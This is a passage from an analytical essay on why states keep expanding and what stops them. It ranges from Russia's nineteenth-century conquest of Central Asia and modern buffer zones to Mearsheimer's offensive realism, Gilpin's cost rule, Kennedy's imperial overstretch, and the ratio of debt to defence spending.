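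The planners had also considered the river Arys as a border. Miliutin now rejected it because Russia had to control both banks to protect the road along the valley. He hoped that Cherniaev would find a mountain spur or a watershed between Chimkent and Tashkent. But a government that needs both sides of a mountain pass cannot use the ridge as its border either.

In November 1864 the foreign minister, Prince Alexander Gorchakov, sent Russia's embassies a circular defending the advance. He wrote that "imperious necessity", more than ambition, had driven the United States, France, Holland and Britain forward in the same way, in a passage reproduced in *today in History* on the Afghan history site Mundigak. The Duke of Argyll, a former Secretary of State for India, went through the circular point by point in the House of Lords in 1885, in a speech recorded in Hansard. Gorchakov argued that Russia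 had to subdue the nomads who raided its frontier. Once they lived peacefully, tribes further off would start to raid them, and Russia would have to subdue those tribes too. Sending an expedition and then withdrawing it would not help, he said, because the raiders would soon forget the lesson and take the withdrawal for weakness.

Each conquest therefore supplies the reason for the next, so Gorchakov had to explain why the process would ever end. He argued that farmers and merchants make better neighbours than nomads because their attachment to the soil and more developed social organisation allow a government to deal with them. He wanted Russia's frontier to "swallow up" the nomads and stop where settled country began. The advance had reached the edge of Khoqand's settled lands, which he said fixed the position "at which we must stop".

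Argyll noticed that this "must" was not a promise. Gorchakov had explained that going further would bring serious sacrifices and contests with stronger powers, and a limit set by such difficulties moves when expansion gets easier. Morrison thinks Gorchakov was probably sincere, since the Central Asian frontier had troubled his ministry for decades. In the same circular, Gorchakov complained that "the greatest difficulty consists in knowing how to stop".

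### From Tashkent to the Pamirs

Seven months later Cherniaev took Tashkent, a large trading city beyond Gorchakov's line. The Russians had no plans to go further and hoped to make the city the centre of a puppet khanate and withdraw most of their garrisons to the steppe. But its capture helped provoke the Amir of Bukhara, who ruled the next state to the south-west, into declaring war. In August 1865 Cherniaev got permission for an outpost south of Tashkent, and in 1866 another general used similar arguments to justify taking the city of Khujand.

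The Russians captured Samarkand in 1868 and made Bukhara a protectorate. They did the same to Khiva, a khanate south of the Aral Sea, in 1873, and annexed what remained of Khoqand in 1876. Further west, they stormed the Turkmen fortress of Geok Tepe in January 1881, killing some 15,000 defenders and civilians. The oasis of Merv submitted in 1884. In March 1885 the Russians defeated Afghan troops at Panjdeh, near the Afghan border, and Britain prepared for war.

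Gorchakov's rule explains some of these conquests better than others. The Turkmens raided their neighbours for slaves, and Argyll cited reports that farmers were returning to land around Merv that they had been too frightened to cultivate. But Samarkand and the towns of Ferghana belonged to the kind of settled society that was supposed to make a good neighbour. Argyll avoided this problem by calling the tribes of Khiva and Bukhara "essentially robber tribes", a poor description of states built around ancient trading cities.

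Russia finally stopped where it met British power. The Foreign Office's *Correspondence with Russia Respecting Central Asia* (1873) records that the two governments had agreed to keep an "intermediary" zone between their possessions and to use Afghanistan for the purpose. Gorchakov then argued that two mountain districts, Badakhshan and Wakhan, should stay independent of Afghanistan and act as a second buffer in front of it. If the Afghan ruler held them, he argued, the ruler would come into contact with Bukhara and Khoqand and might quarrel with them. Britain insisted that both districts belonged to Afghanistan, and early in 1873 Gorchakov gave way.

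Fixing the whole border took another two decades. Morrison shows that relations with Britain, Iran and Afghanistan determined where it ran. The Russians never found the natural frontier they had been looking for. In the west, surveyors used trigonometry to draw a largely arbitrary line. In 1895 Britain and Russia divided the Pamirs, the high plateau at the eastern end, and left Afghanistan a strip only about 15 kilometres wide in places, so that the two empires would not touch. Many Russian officers still believed that the true frontier was the Hindu Kush, well inside Afghanistan.

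Russia had therefore reached a limit imposed from outside, and at least some of its officers were far from satisfied. The line held for more than thirty years after Britain, which had enforced it, left India in 1947. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, it did so to rescue a client government across its border, which is one way a buffer becomes a possession.

### The British version

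British governments in the nineteenth century often considered new colonies a waste of money. The historian John Galbraith's *The “Turbulent Frontier” as a Factor in British Expansion* (1960) describes how the businessmen who shaped policy favoured thinkers who regarded the empire as an anachronism. The empire still kept growing, and Galbraith found part of the explanation in India, Malaya and South Africa. A governor had to keep order in his colony, but disorder kept spilling over the border, and instructions from London could take months to arrive. He would annex the troublesome district and then face new trouble beyond the new border.

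Governors did not always get their way. Trouble on the frontier gives the person in charge a reason to advance, but someone else usually has to pay for it. In 1848 the governor of the Cape annexed the country between the Orange and Vaal rivers. The British government found it too expensive to hold and gave it up six years later.

Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher argued in *Africa and the Victorians* (1961) that concern for India drew Britain as far as the African lakes, nearly 5,000 kilometres from Bombay. India was Britain's most valuable possession, and after 1869 the shortest route there ran through the Suez Canal. Britain occupied Egypt in 1882, when a nationalist revolt seemed to threaten the canal. Egypt depends on the Nile, so British ministers began to worry about who controlled the upper river. Britain declared a protectorate over Uganda in 1894, started a railway from the coast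 to reach it, and conquered Sudan between 1896 and 1898. At the end of that campaign, Britain and France nearly went to war over Fashoda, a decaying fort on the White Nile.

Each step made some sense if one accepted the step before it. But the first claim is disputed, because other historians think Britain occupied Egypt largely to protect investors who held Egyptian debt. Lord Salisbury, the prime minister who did most to secure the upper Nile, knew how easily such reasoning could be taken too far. He once joked that soldiers would garrison the Moon to protect Britain from Mars if they had their way.

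### People who profit from the next advance

The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought this kind of explanation was usually an excuse. In an essay on imperialism published just after the First World War, he mocked the way Romans justified their conquests. He said that when no Roman interest was in danger, they found an ally whose interests were, or invented an ally if they had none. "Rome was always being attacked by evil-minded neighbors," he wrote. In his view, Rome's great landowners needed foreign wars to distract poorer citizens from demands for reform. More generally, he thought that a warrior class created to fight real wars keeps looking for new ones after the danger has passed.

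Rome did have dangerous enemies. Gauls sacked the city in the early fourth century BC, and Hannibal spent about fifteen years fighting in Italy. Schumpeter's scorn is more convincing for later wars. In 58 BC Julius Caesar marched into Gaul to protect a Roman province and some Gallic allies from a migrating people. Within three years he had crossed the Rhine and landed in Britain. He was also ambitious and had been heavily in debt, and the campaign made him rich. Wolfers had such cases in mind when he wrote that security may be only a "cloak" for more enticing demands.

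*Myths of Empire* (1991), by the American political scientist Jack Snyder, explains how groups within a country can push it to expand in the name of security. The book examines Germany, Japan, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States. Snyder notes that expansion often benefits a few groups greatly while the whole country bears the burden. An army may want a land war, a navy may want a fleet, and exporters may want a protected market. None of them can get its way alone, so they support one another's projects, and the country ends up with more expansion than any of them wanted. To persuade everyone else, they say that national security depends on it. They may argue that one loss will lead to others, or that the enemy is about to attack but will back down if confronted. After years of repetition, leaders may believe their own propaganda, or find that voters believe it and will not let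 them retreat.

Snyder expected overexpansion to be worst where a few powerful groups share control of the government, as in Germany before 1914 and Japan in the 1930s. He expected less of it in democracies, because the people who bear the burden can vote, and in states under one ruler or a unified leadership, because those leaders have to consider the burden on the whole country.

Both accounts explain part of what happened in Central Asia. The frontier argument fits the early 1860s well. The forts on the Syr Darya needed grain, the road ran through Chimkent, and a large Khoqandi force was massing there when Cherniaev decided to attack. The argument also explains why the Russians took so much land that was hardly worth having. Morrison points out that their Central Asian frontier was as difficult and expensive to defend as India was for the British, but brought fewer economic and military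 advantages.

Up to the fall of Tashkent, officials in St Petersburg costed every stage of the Russian conquest of Central Asia and the tsar approved it personally, which does not fit Galbraith's picture of distant officers dragging their government along. Armies also could not cross the steppe without camels, and the 1839 expedition against Khiva had needed more than 10,000 of them, which took 18 months to collect. Morrison thinks Cherniaev affected the timing of the conquest much more than its direction.

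The rewards for conquest give Snyder's theory some support. After the victory at Chimkent, Cherniaev received two decorations, and the tsar wrote "A Glorious Affair" on a report of it. Cherniaev set off for Tashkent in 1865 before his new superior could arrive and share the credit. The finance and foreign ministries often opposed the war ministry, and almost always lost because the tsar backed the soldiers. Even senior officials did not agree on what the conquests were for. The historian Sergei Abashin discusses interior minister Pyotr Valuyev's remark about the capture of Tashkent: "No one knows why or for what purpose."

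Russia's border talks with Khoqand also count against the frontier argument. According to a Khoqandi chronicler who took part, the two sides discussed a border on the Arys in the summer of 1864, and that winter Cherniaev himself proposed one at a caravanserai halfway between Chimkent and Tashkent. Khoqand's leader rejected both, the first because he would have lost control of a tribe on the Russian side. The chronicler wrote decades later and may have misremembered. Morrison doubts that the Russians would have kept either agreement, because they did not accept that Khoqand had any legitimate claim to the land. If Russia had wanted only a quiet border, it would have tried harder to agree on one with Khoqand.

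Still, the Russian case lacks the coalition Snyder describes. Soviet historians blamed the expansion on Moscow's textile manufacturers, who were short of cotton during the American Civil War. But that war began in 1861, eight years after the Russians took their first fortress on the Syr Darya. Morrison has also found no solid evidence that the manufacturers directed policy. One ministry and one autocrat were enough to drive the expansion, although Snyder would have expected an autocrat to weigh its drawbacks.

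Morrison himself gives most weight to prestige. Russian leaders assumed that a great power subdued weaker neighbours, especially insolent ones, and they feared looking weak. Cherniaev's first attack on Tashkent, in October 1864, had failed with 16 dead and 62 wounded. Miliutin especially regretted the defeat because Russia had so few troops in Asia that it relied more on "moral authority" than on material strength. Russia now had a reputation for winning to defend as well as territory, and any defeat could threaten that reputation, wherever the frontier lay.

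### Buffer zones since 2024

Governments still use the frontier argument, and Israel's border with Syria shows nearly every step of it. Before 1967, Syrian guns on the Golan Heights could fire on Israeli farms in Galilee below. Israel captured the heights that year, Israelis settled there, and in 1981 the government extended Israeli law to them, which most other countries regard as an illegal annexation. When Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, Israeli troops moved into the buffer zone beyond the heights, about 235 square kilometres that United Nations observers had patrolled since 1974, and took the Syrian summit of Mount Hermon. The army said it was protecting the communities on the Golan. A week later the Israeli government approved a plan to double the population there, and in February 2025 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu demanded that three provinces of southern Syria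 be free of Syrian troops. Israel had taken the Golan to protect the farms in Galilee, and it now wanted a buffer to protect the Israeli towns on the Golan and a demilitarised area beyond that buffer.

However, Israel had stayed behind the 1974 line for fifty years. It advanced when the Syrian army collapsed. That army had been the force most likely to resist an advance, and it had also kept armed groups away from the line. Its collapse gave Israel both an opportunity and a reason for fear, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

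Israel held a security zone in southern Lebanon from 1985 to 2000 with the help of a local militia, and the Lebanese movement Hezbollah built much of its reputation by fighting the occupation. When Israel withdrew, thousands of militiamen and their relatives fled to Israel. After another war with Hezbollah, a ceasefire in November 2024 required Israeli troops to withdraw again. In February 2025 they left most of the area but kept five hilltop positions. Israel said it needed these to protect its northern towns, which some 60,000 people had to leave during the fighting.

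Russia's buffer zone in Ukraine is a more extreme case. In May 2025 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russian forces were creating one along the border to protect Russian regions such as Belgorod and Kursk from attack. Ukrainian forces had shelled Belgorod and occupied part of Kursk in 2024, but only after Russia's full invasion in 2022, so the buffer was meant to remove a danger that the invasion had created. In June 2025 Putin said that the zone in Ukraine's Sumy region was roughly ten kilometres deep, and he did not rule out taking the city of Sumy. Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, had already posted a map on which the zone covered almost all of Ukraine, and warned that it could become that large if Western military aid continued.

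Medvedev may only have wanted to frighten Ukraine's supporters, but the map follows from the idea that a buffer must be wider than the range of the enemy's weapons. A ten-kilometre buffer puts mortars out of range. Ordinary artillery can fire about three times as far, some Western missiles given to Ukraine can fly 250 kilometres or more, and Ukrainian drones have hit targets over 1,000 kilometres from the border. A state that insists on being out of range will need a wider buffer every time its enemy acquires a longer-range weapon, even if nobody settles in the buffer it already has.

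## Would control of one's own region be enough?

A state that keeps widening its land buffers may eventually reach an ocean, which is wider than any buffer an army could take. The offensive realist John Mearsheimer thinks great powers that get that far stop expanding there. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001, updated 2014), he argues that the safest position a state can realistically hope for is regional hegemony, which means being the only great power in its part of the world.

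### From survival to hegemony

Mearsheimer begins with five assumptions, which Slenzok (2025) examines in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer’s Offensive Realism?*:

1. States live under anarchy.
2. Great powers have some ability to attack one another.
3. No state can be sure what the others intend.
4. Survival is the main goal of great powers. By survival he means keeping their territory and running their own political systems.
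5. Great powers are rational. They understand their surroundings and consider the distant results of their actions as well as the immediate ones.

None of these assumptions includes a wish to conquer, but a state that fears attack and has no protector must rely on its own strength. Weak states seldom attack much stronger ones, so the fearful state tries to become stronger than its rivals. The safest state would be a hegemon, which Mearsheimer defines as a state so powerful that no other could put up a serious fight against it.

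This list is close to the four-premise argument for unlimited acquisition, but it omits the premise that more power always makes a state safer. Mearsheimer supports that premise separately, with historical evidence that conquest often succeeds and benefits the conqueror.

Defensive realists accept nearly the same assumptions as Mearsheimer without concluding that states should seek hegemony. Glenn Snyder (2002), in *Mearsheimer's World*, traced the disagreement to Mearsheimer's unstated assumption that great powers value security much more highly than other realists suppose. Mearsheimer's own explanation is that a state unsure how much power will be enough wants a margin for error, and that only hegemony provides a large enough one.

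Slenzok replies that uncertainty is normal in human affairs. Business owners invest without knowing what customers will want, and they don't assume the worst about every customer. Uncertainty may justify a margin of safety, but Mearsheimer's argument requires one so large that nothing else a state wants can outweigh it. Slenzok thinks this amounts to treating security as an absolute value. If extra security becomes less valuable as a state gets safer, many states should be content to be solid regional powers like Turkey.

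One possible defence is that the final gains in power add the most security. Being the only great power in a region may give a state far more lasting safety than being the second-strongest. Glenn Snyder sees a hint of this in Mearsheimer's claim that a state far ahead of its rivals will behave more aggressively, because it has the capability as well as the incentive. As with the half-built wall, increasing returns would give even a state that weighs the drawbacks a reason to keep expanding.

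Mearsheimer also says that great powers expand only when they expect to gain more than they would risk or give up, and otherwise wait for a "more propitious moment". This makes his theory harder to distinguish from Wolfers's view that states weigh each addition to their security against what they must give up for it.

### Why stop at the shore?

Mearsheimer considers global hegemony "virtually impossible" because of what he calls the stopping power of water. He thinks armies decide great wars and are very vulnerable while coming ashore. An invader on land can attack along a wide front and bring up supplies by road and rail, but an invader from the sea can land only what its ships can carry, usually on a few suitable beaches, while the defender sends reserves by train.

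According to Peter Gowan's review of the book in New Left Review, Mearsheimer examined seaborne invasions from 1799 onwards and found no case in which a great power had launched one against territory that another great power was defending well. The Allies landed in Normandy in 1944, but most of the German army was then fighting the Soviet Union.

A regional hegemon therefore stops, but it would still be safer if it ruled the world. Mearsheimer makes an exception to his rule about global hegemony for a state with "clear-cut nuclear superiority", which could devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation. *John Mearsheimer on International Relations, Great Power Politics* (Lind, 2018) also quotes him as saying that the United States would do better to remain the only great power than to face China as an equal. A regional hegemon is therefore not sated, because it would take more if it could.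 The limit on it is external where a landing is bound to fail, and a cost limit where a landing might succeed but with terrible losses.

Water also protects the hegemon at home, which complicates this answer. Mearsheimer wrote in *We Asked John Mearsheimer* that the United States has no need to dominate the globe, because its geography, power and nuclear arsenal make it "remarkably secure". That sounds much closer to satiation. He can hold both views if world domination would add only a little safety, which the United States would accept if it could get it without fighting but should not fight for.

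The defensive realist Barry Posen thought states had historically been more content with what they had than Mearsheimer allowed. In *The Best Defense*, a review in The National Interest, he observed that Britain had an army on the European continent after Napoleon's defeat, and that both Britain and the United States had armies there after the First World War. These armies went home, and Posen concluded that the two countries felt safe enough to leave once the would-be hegemon was beaten. Mearsheimer could answer that staying to rule Europe would have meant fighting the other victors with supplies brought by sea. The withdrawals fit either explanation, but the difficulty of landing troops cannot explain them, because the armies were already ashore.

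The United States also does not rule all the territory it could reach by land. Rosecrance (2002), in *War and Peace*, quotes Mearsheimer's explanation that nationalism would have made it very difficult to subdue the Canadians and Mexicans and turn them into Americans. Hegemony over them was enough, and annexing them would have been too expensive.

### One success and five failures

In *The Gathering Storm* (2010), a lecture on China's rise, Mearsheimer counts one successful regional hegemon and five great powers that tried and failed.

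The United States began in 1783 as thirteen weak states on the Atlantic coast. It expanded to the Pacific and worked to push the European powers out of the Americas. By 1898, no other great power there could challenge it.

Napoleonic France controlled most of Europe west of Russia by 1812, directly or through allies. It lost an army in Russia that year, and a coalition of the other great powers then defeated it.

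Imperial Germany fought Russia, France and Britain from 1914. It forced Russia out of the war but lost in the west, where American troops had joined its enemies.

Imperial Japan took Korea, Manchuria, much of eastern China and then most of South-East Asia. It attacked the United States in 1941, and by 1945 it had lost the whole empire.

Nazi Germany conquered most of Europe and reached the outskirts of Moscow in 1941. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States destroyed it within four years.

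The Soviet Union dominated Eastern Europe after 1945, but an American-led alliance kept it out of Western Europe. Mearsheimer himself says experts still disagree about whether the Soviet Union wanted to dominate Eurasia.

The American success depended a good deal on weak opposition. Mexico was much poorer than the United States. Britain was the one power that might have stopped the United States, but it stayed out of the Civil War. Posen thought an offensive realist should find Britain's restraint puzzling, since helping the South could have split a future rival in two.

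Germany is also a difficult case for Mearsheimer's theory. He says that it accepted the existing order between 1871 and 1900 because further expansion would have started a war it was likely to lose, and that by 1903 it was strong enough to bid for hegemony. But Germany did not attack in 1905, when France was isolated and Japan had just beaten Russia. Gowan notes that Mearsheimer concedes his theory cannot explain this. Glenn Snyder objects more generally that no amount of peaceful behaviour can count against the theory if it assumes that every peaceful great power is only waiting for a better moment.

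### The danger of trying

A hegemon may be very safe, but a state has to survive the attempt to become one. Jonathan Kirshner, an American political scientist who defends an older, less mechanical kind of realism, made this objection in *The Tragedy of Offensive Realism* (2012). He thought a bid for hegemony was among the most dangerous things a great power could do, so a state that cared above all about survival would be very reluctant to try.

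Some invented figures show how strong the objection is. Suppose a great power has a 5 per cent risk of destruction over the next fifty years if it stays as it is and a 1 per cent risk if it becomes a hegemon, and that half of all failed bids for hegemony end in destruction. With a one-in-six chance of success, the success rate in Mearsheimer's cases, bidding raises the risk of destruction to about 42 per cent. A bid makes the state safer only if its chance of success is above 92 per cent. If the state already faces a 30 per cent risk, that threshold falls to 41 per cent, so bidding makes most sense for a power that is strong but in serious danger.

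Mearsheimer replies that the losers took calculated risks and came close to winning. Threatened states struggle to unite against a strong one because each hopes another will do the fighting. Germany might have won in 1918 or 1941, and a government deciding whether to bid for dominance cannot know that it will fail. This shows that some bids were not hopeless, but a good chance of winning does not justify a bid when the state would be fairly safe without one.

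Defeated great powers have also survived more often than the theory suggests. France kept its independence after Waterloo, and Germany kept most of its territory in 1919. Gowan regards Germany after 1945 as the only real case of a defeated great power being torn apart, though Austria-Hungary also broke up as it lost the First World War. If defeat is seldom fatal, a failed bid is less dangerous than in my example. But an attack by another state is also less dangerous, so fear for survival gives a state less reason to bid at all.

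Some of the states that tried to dominate their regions were probably not seeking security. Glenn Snyder doubts that security was Nazi Germany's main motive. Rosecrance points out that in 1941 nobody was asking Japan to give up home territory, and that Japan was fighting for imperial gains of a kind that the European powers abandoned after the war.

Kirshner applies the same test to China, asking whether its survival is really in jeopardy if it does not try to dominate Asia (quoted in Karkour, 2026, *Public intellectual and the prison of theory*). China has nuclear weapons, a huge population and a territory the size of a continent. Mearsheimer thinks much the same advantages make the United States secure, although China does not have oceans on every side and has stronger neighbours. He still expects China to seek hegemony, less by conquering those neighbours than by limiting what they may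 do and pushing American forces out of the region. Karkour also cites Stephen Walt, a defensive realist, who thinks China would find this much harder than the United States did because East Asia is full of major industrial powers.

### A rival on the far side of the ocean

Mearsheimer says a regional hegemon must stop any other state from dominating another region, and he uses this to explain why the United States opposed Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union. But if oceans protect the hegemon, it is not obvious why it should care who dominates a distant continent.

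His reason is that great powers in the same region have to watch each other. Once one of them has beaten the rest, it can send its forces elsewhere and make trouble in the first hegemon's neighbourhood. Posen makes the related argument that a state controlling a whole continent could use the combined wealth to build a navy that no island power could match.

Gowan argued that help from a distant hegemon could never be worth much, because it would have to cross the same water that is supposed to make invasion so hard. He said that virtually the only evidence Mearsheimer had offered was the Zimmermann telegram of 1917, a German offer of alliance that Mexico turned down.

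Mearsheimer's fear of distant powers is consistent with his claim that water makes invasion difficult. Gowan overlooks that a rival with an ally in the hemisphere does not need to fight its way ashore. In 1962 the Soviet Union shipped nuclear missiles and about 40,000 troops to Cuba, and the Cubans helped them unload.

The Soviet Union was able to reach the Caribbean without dominating Europe or Asia, even though it faced a hostile alliance in the west and a worsening quarrel with China in the east. Keeping other regions divided therefore may not keep rivals away, and a hegemon that wants to rule out such visits will have to do more.

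On Mearsheimer's account, the United States had achieved its main possession goal, control of its own region, by 1898. Preventing any other state from dominating Europe or Asia is a milieu goal, which has no end point. The United States fought in two world wars and kept armies overseas throughout the Cold War in pursuit of that goal. It may have needed no territory beyond its own region, but it still could not ignore the rest of the world.

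Trade can also draw a regional hegemon beyond its region. China imports much of its oil from the Middle East, and tankers reach the South China Sea through a few narrow straits. Mearsheimer expects Singapore to side with the United States and close the Malacca Strait to China in a war. China would then need the Lombok or Sunda Strait, which both run through Indonesia and open into the ocean north-west of Australia, so he expects Chinese strategists to pay close attention to Indonesia and Australia however secure China's own coast becomes.

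Karkour questions whether a hegemon is still protecting its survival. Mearsheimer calls containing China a defensive strategy, but Karkour argues that it would mainly preserve America's privileged position and might even endanger the country's survival by making nuclear war more likely. Wolfers noted earlier that major powers usually worry more about their rank and possessions than about their existence. A hegemon that counts its rank among its core values will regard any equal as a threat, even one that never plans to attack.

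### Do aims grow with success?

Christopher Layne, another American realist, doubts that the United States ever settled for its own region. In a 2002 article he called the country the "poster child" for offensive realism, and in *The Peace of Illusions* (2006) he argued that since the 1940s it had sought hegemony in Western Europe, East Asia and the Persian Gulf. According to the encyclopedia article *Offensive realism*, Layne does not believe that water can turn a power-maximizing state into one content with the status quo. If a regional hegemon still feels insecure, he argues, it should seek global hegemony.

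American behaviour after the Cold War gives Layne some support. Mearsheimer expected American troops to leave Europe within about two decades of 2001, because no state there looked able to dominate the continent. Tens of thousands were still there in 2020. Posen had already pointed out in his review that the United States was trying to expand its influence even though it no longer faced an equal. He thought this went beyond what American security required but was just what Mearsheimer's theory should have predicted.

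In *The Great Delusion* (2018), the book Lind reviews, Mearsheimer blames liberal ideology for American expansion, arguing that a liberal state with no rival great power will almost always try to remake other countries in its own image. Layne's 2006 book also gives a large role to America's wish for open markets and like-minded governments. If either is right about these motives, American expansion is weaker evidence about the search for security than it first seems. Still, the United States went further after its main rival collapsed, as a state unsatisfied with controlling its own region would.

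*Beyond Victory*, a 1997 article by the political scientist Eric Labs, argues that states enlarge their war aims when success on the battlefield gives them the opportunity. This is a more general reason to doubt that any end point will hold. In the Korean War, for example, the United States intervened in June 1950 to restore South Korea's border. After a successful landing at Inchon in September, it tried to unify the whole peninsula, until Chinese troops drove its forces back. By the summer of 1951 it was willing to settle for a line near the old border. American aims depended on how the war was going, so restoring the border had not been the most the United States wanted.

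Russia's war in Ukraine poses a similar problem for Mearsheimer. Karkour recalls that in 2014 Mearsheimer rejected the idea that Putin meant to conquer more of Ukraine after taking Crimea. In 2022 Mearsheimer wrote that Russia's territorial goals appeared to have "expanded markedly since the war started", but he still described Russia's original purpose as defensive. Labs's argument could reconcile these statements, since a state may begin with a limited aim and enlarge it later. It would also mean that a government could sincerely promise to stop at a certain line and later go past it.

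### If oceans were easier to cross

Japan is hard to reconcile with the view that water stops states from expanding. It was an island power, yet it crossed the sea to conquer Korea and much of China. Mearsheimer attributes this to the weakness of its opponents on the mainland. Rosecrance replies that the strength of a state's opponents, rather than water, must then determine whether it can expand.

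The two explanations are compatible if crossing water reduces the force a state can use. Suppose a state has 100 units of power at home but can bring only 25 across an ocean. It can defeat a country there with 15 units but not a great power with 40. If better ships and aircraft let it bring 50, it could defeat that great power and perhaps go on to the next. Its aims would be the same, but the limit of its expansion would have moved from its own region towards the whole world.

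The same improvement would leave Mearsheimer's regional hegemon less safe at home, because an equally strong rival across the ocean could now send 50 units against it instead of 25. The hegemon would have new reasons to expand, since it would have more to fear from distant states and a better chance of conquering them.

Gowan thought technology had already weakened the barrier, and cited America's ability to send a large army to the Persian Gulf for the war of 1991. But those troops had more than five months to arrive and unloaded at Saudi ports with the Saudi government's permission. Recent fighting at sea suggests defended coasts may even be getting harder to approach. Since 2022 Ukraine, which has almost no large warships, has used missiles and drones to sink several Russian ships and drive much of the Black Sea Fleet away from Crimea.

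Controlling a region, like holding a buffer province, gives little protection against nuclear missiles. The nuclear superiority that Mearsheimer treats as a route to global hegemony would give much more. Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 until 1949, and it did not use them to demand that the rest of the world submit. But it had only about fifty bombs in mid-1948, probably too few to make such a demand credible.

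## Do rising costs and resistance stop expansion?

Oceans make expansion expensive, but so do the garrisons, roads and officials a conqueror has to pay for, all of which cost more where its subjects resent it. In the chapter *Growth and Expansion* of *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), the American political scientist Robert Gilpin covers these burdens with a single rule. A state will try to extend its territory, political influence and economic reach until the marginal cost of further change, meaning the cost of the next step alone, equals or exceeds the marginal benefit. The rule applies to greedy and fearful states alike, because added safety counts as a benefit just as tribute does.

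### The sixth province

Suppose that every province yields 10 units a year and that the *n*th province costs 2*n* a year to hold, since each new one is further away or has more stubborn inhabitants. The fifth province costs 10, which is what it yields, and a sixth would cost 12, so the state stops at five.

Now suppose the state recruits soldiers in the provinces it conquers and feeds them on local taxes, so the *n*th province costs only 0.5*n*. It then stops at twenty provinces. If it governs so well that no province ever costs as much as 10, it never stops expanding.

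The state wants the same thing in all three cases. It takes fifteen more provinces once the cost of expansion falls, so it was never satisfied with five.

A state can also pass its limit without noticing. With the original costs, five provinces bring in 50 and cost 30, for a profit of 20. Each of the next four loses money, and together they use up that profit, so nine provinces bring in 90 and cost 90. Officials who check only whether the empire as a whole pays for itself will see no loss until the tenth province.

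Gilpin wrote in another chapter, *Stability and Change*, that states act on the benefits and costs they expect. The Greek geographer Strabo compared the two for Britain early in the first century AD. He thought holding the island would take at least a legion and some cavalry, whose pay would use up the tribute, while Rome already collected customs duties on British trade. The emperor Claudius invaded in AD 43 anyway, probably because he was new, insecure and needed a victory. A century later the historian Appian wrote that Rome spent more on some provinces than it received from them, and kept them because giving them up seemed dishonourable.

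Appian also claimed to have seen envoys from poor peoples ask to become Roman subjects, and said the emperor rejected them as useless. The refusal is equally consistent with satiation, since Rome would not have had to fight for the land, and with a cost limit, since even a willing province needs governors and soldiers.

### How far strength reaches

In *Conflict and Defense* (1962), the economist Kenneth Boulding explained that each new conquest tends to be harder than the last because a state's power shrinks as it acts further from home. He called the rate of this decline the "loss-of-strength gradient". Hui (2004), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, considers this loss of strength the most important cost of expansion.

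Suppose one state has 100 units of strength at home and another has 60. Their capitals are 6,000 kilometres apart, and each state loses 10 units for every 1,000 kilometres its army travels. The stronger state would reach the weaker one's capital with only 40 units, so the weaker state is safe there. The two are equally strong 5,000 kilometres from the stronger state's capital, and their border will tend to settle near that point. If railways halve the loss, the stronger state arrives at the other capital with 70 units and can win. In this model, the sea protects Mearsheimer's regional hegemon because an attacking army loses strength unusually fast when crossing it.

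Gilpin thought that better transport, communications and weapons had reduced this loss of strength. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) lists other advantages he saw in growth. A larger state can provide security at a lower cost per subject, it no longer pays tolls at borders it has absorbed, and in farming societies, taking land directly adds to its wealth. Gilpin concluded that in every known civilization, one state had tended to unify the system under its own empire. So although his rule implies that expansion ends, in much of history it ended only after an empire had taken over most of the world it knew.

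He did not think an empire could stay there, because rivals copy its weapons and methods, and the cost of holding what it has tends to rise faster than its ability to pay.

### Overstretch

The historian Paul Kennedy made a similar argument famous in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). A state needs wealth to support its armed forces, and it usually needs armed forces to gain and protect wealth. But economies grow at different speeds. A leading power takes on commitments while it is richest and keeps them after others have begun to catch up. To stay as safe as before, it spends more on its forces. That leaves less to invest, so its growth slows and its commitments become harder to defend. Kennedy called the result "imperial overstretch". In the province example, this is like costs rising from 2*n* to 2.5*n*, so that only four of the state's five provinces are still worth holding.

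One of Kennedy's main cases is the Habsburg family, which in the sixteenth century held Spain, the Low Countries, much of Italy and the silver mines of the Americas. The Habsburgs fought France, the Ottoman Empire, Dutch rebels and England, often several of them at once. In 1575 Philip II of Spain suspended payments to his creditors. The next year his unpaid soldiers sacked Antwerp, the richest city in the Low Countries, and killed thousands of people. Provinces that had stayed loyal then sided with the rebels, so the army Philip had sent to hold the Low Countries contributed to his loss of much of the region. When he died in 1598, he owed about 100 million ducats, and interest took roughly two thirds of his revenue.

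Overstretch did not stop Philip from expanding, however. In 1580, five years after he suspended payments, he claimed the throne of Portugal and took the country and its overseas empire. In *Lending to the Borrower from Hell* (2014), the economic historians Mauricio Drelichman and Hans-Joachim Voth reconstruct his accounts and argue that his debts were sustainable and that bankers kept lending to him because it was profitable. His successors held most of Spanish America until the nineteenth century. A state can apparently be overstretched for a very long time without giving up most of what it holds.

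Many of Kennedy's readers cared most about his last chapter, which suggested that the United States had more interests and obligations than it could defend at once. The political scientist Joseph Nye replied in *Bound to Lead* (1990) that America's share of world output had been abnormally large in 1945, because the war had ruined its competitors, and that much of the later decline was a return to normal. The country was spending about 6 per cent of its output on defence, less than in the 1950s. Nye also thought it could often get its way by attracting others, which he called soft power. Samuel Huntington argued that Americans were endangering their economy by consuming too much rather than by keeping soldiers in Germany.

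Then the Soviet Union, which spent a much larger share of its output on arms, collapsed first. Kennedy had also described Soviet troubles, so events supported his explanation of decline better than his warning to Americans. By 2002 he was marvelling at how cheaply the United States could be the world's only superpower.

His test of overstretch was also very strict. An insurance company isn't insolvent just because it couldn't pay if every house it covered burned down on the same night. Similarly, a great power that couldn't defend all its commitments at once may be safe as long as its enemies are unlikely to attack together, although Philip's often did.

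### Expansion on credit

Borrowing lets a state go beyond its cost limit and leave a later government to pay. Ferguson (2025) writes in *Ferguson's Law* that any great power that spends more on servicing its debt than on defence "risks ceasing to be a great power".

The United States crossed Ferguson's line in 2024, when its interest payments exceeded its defence spending. Fortune (2026) describes this as the first sustained crossing in recent memory. For 2026, the Hoover Institution, where Ferguson works, compares $1 trillion of interest with $960 billion of defence spending. Net interest rose from 1.5 per cent of the economy in 2021 to over 3.2 per cent in 2025. Total debt has passed $40 trillion, according to *Yield surge and Treasury buyback*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard. The editorial treats decline beyond Ferguson's line as irreversible, although Ferguson himself claims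 only a risk.

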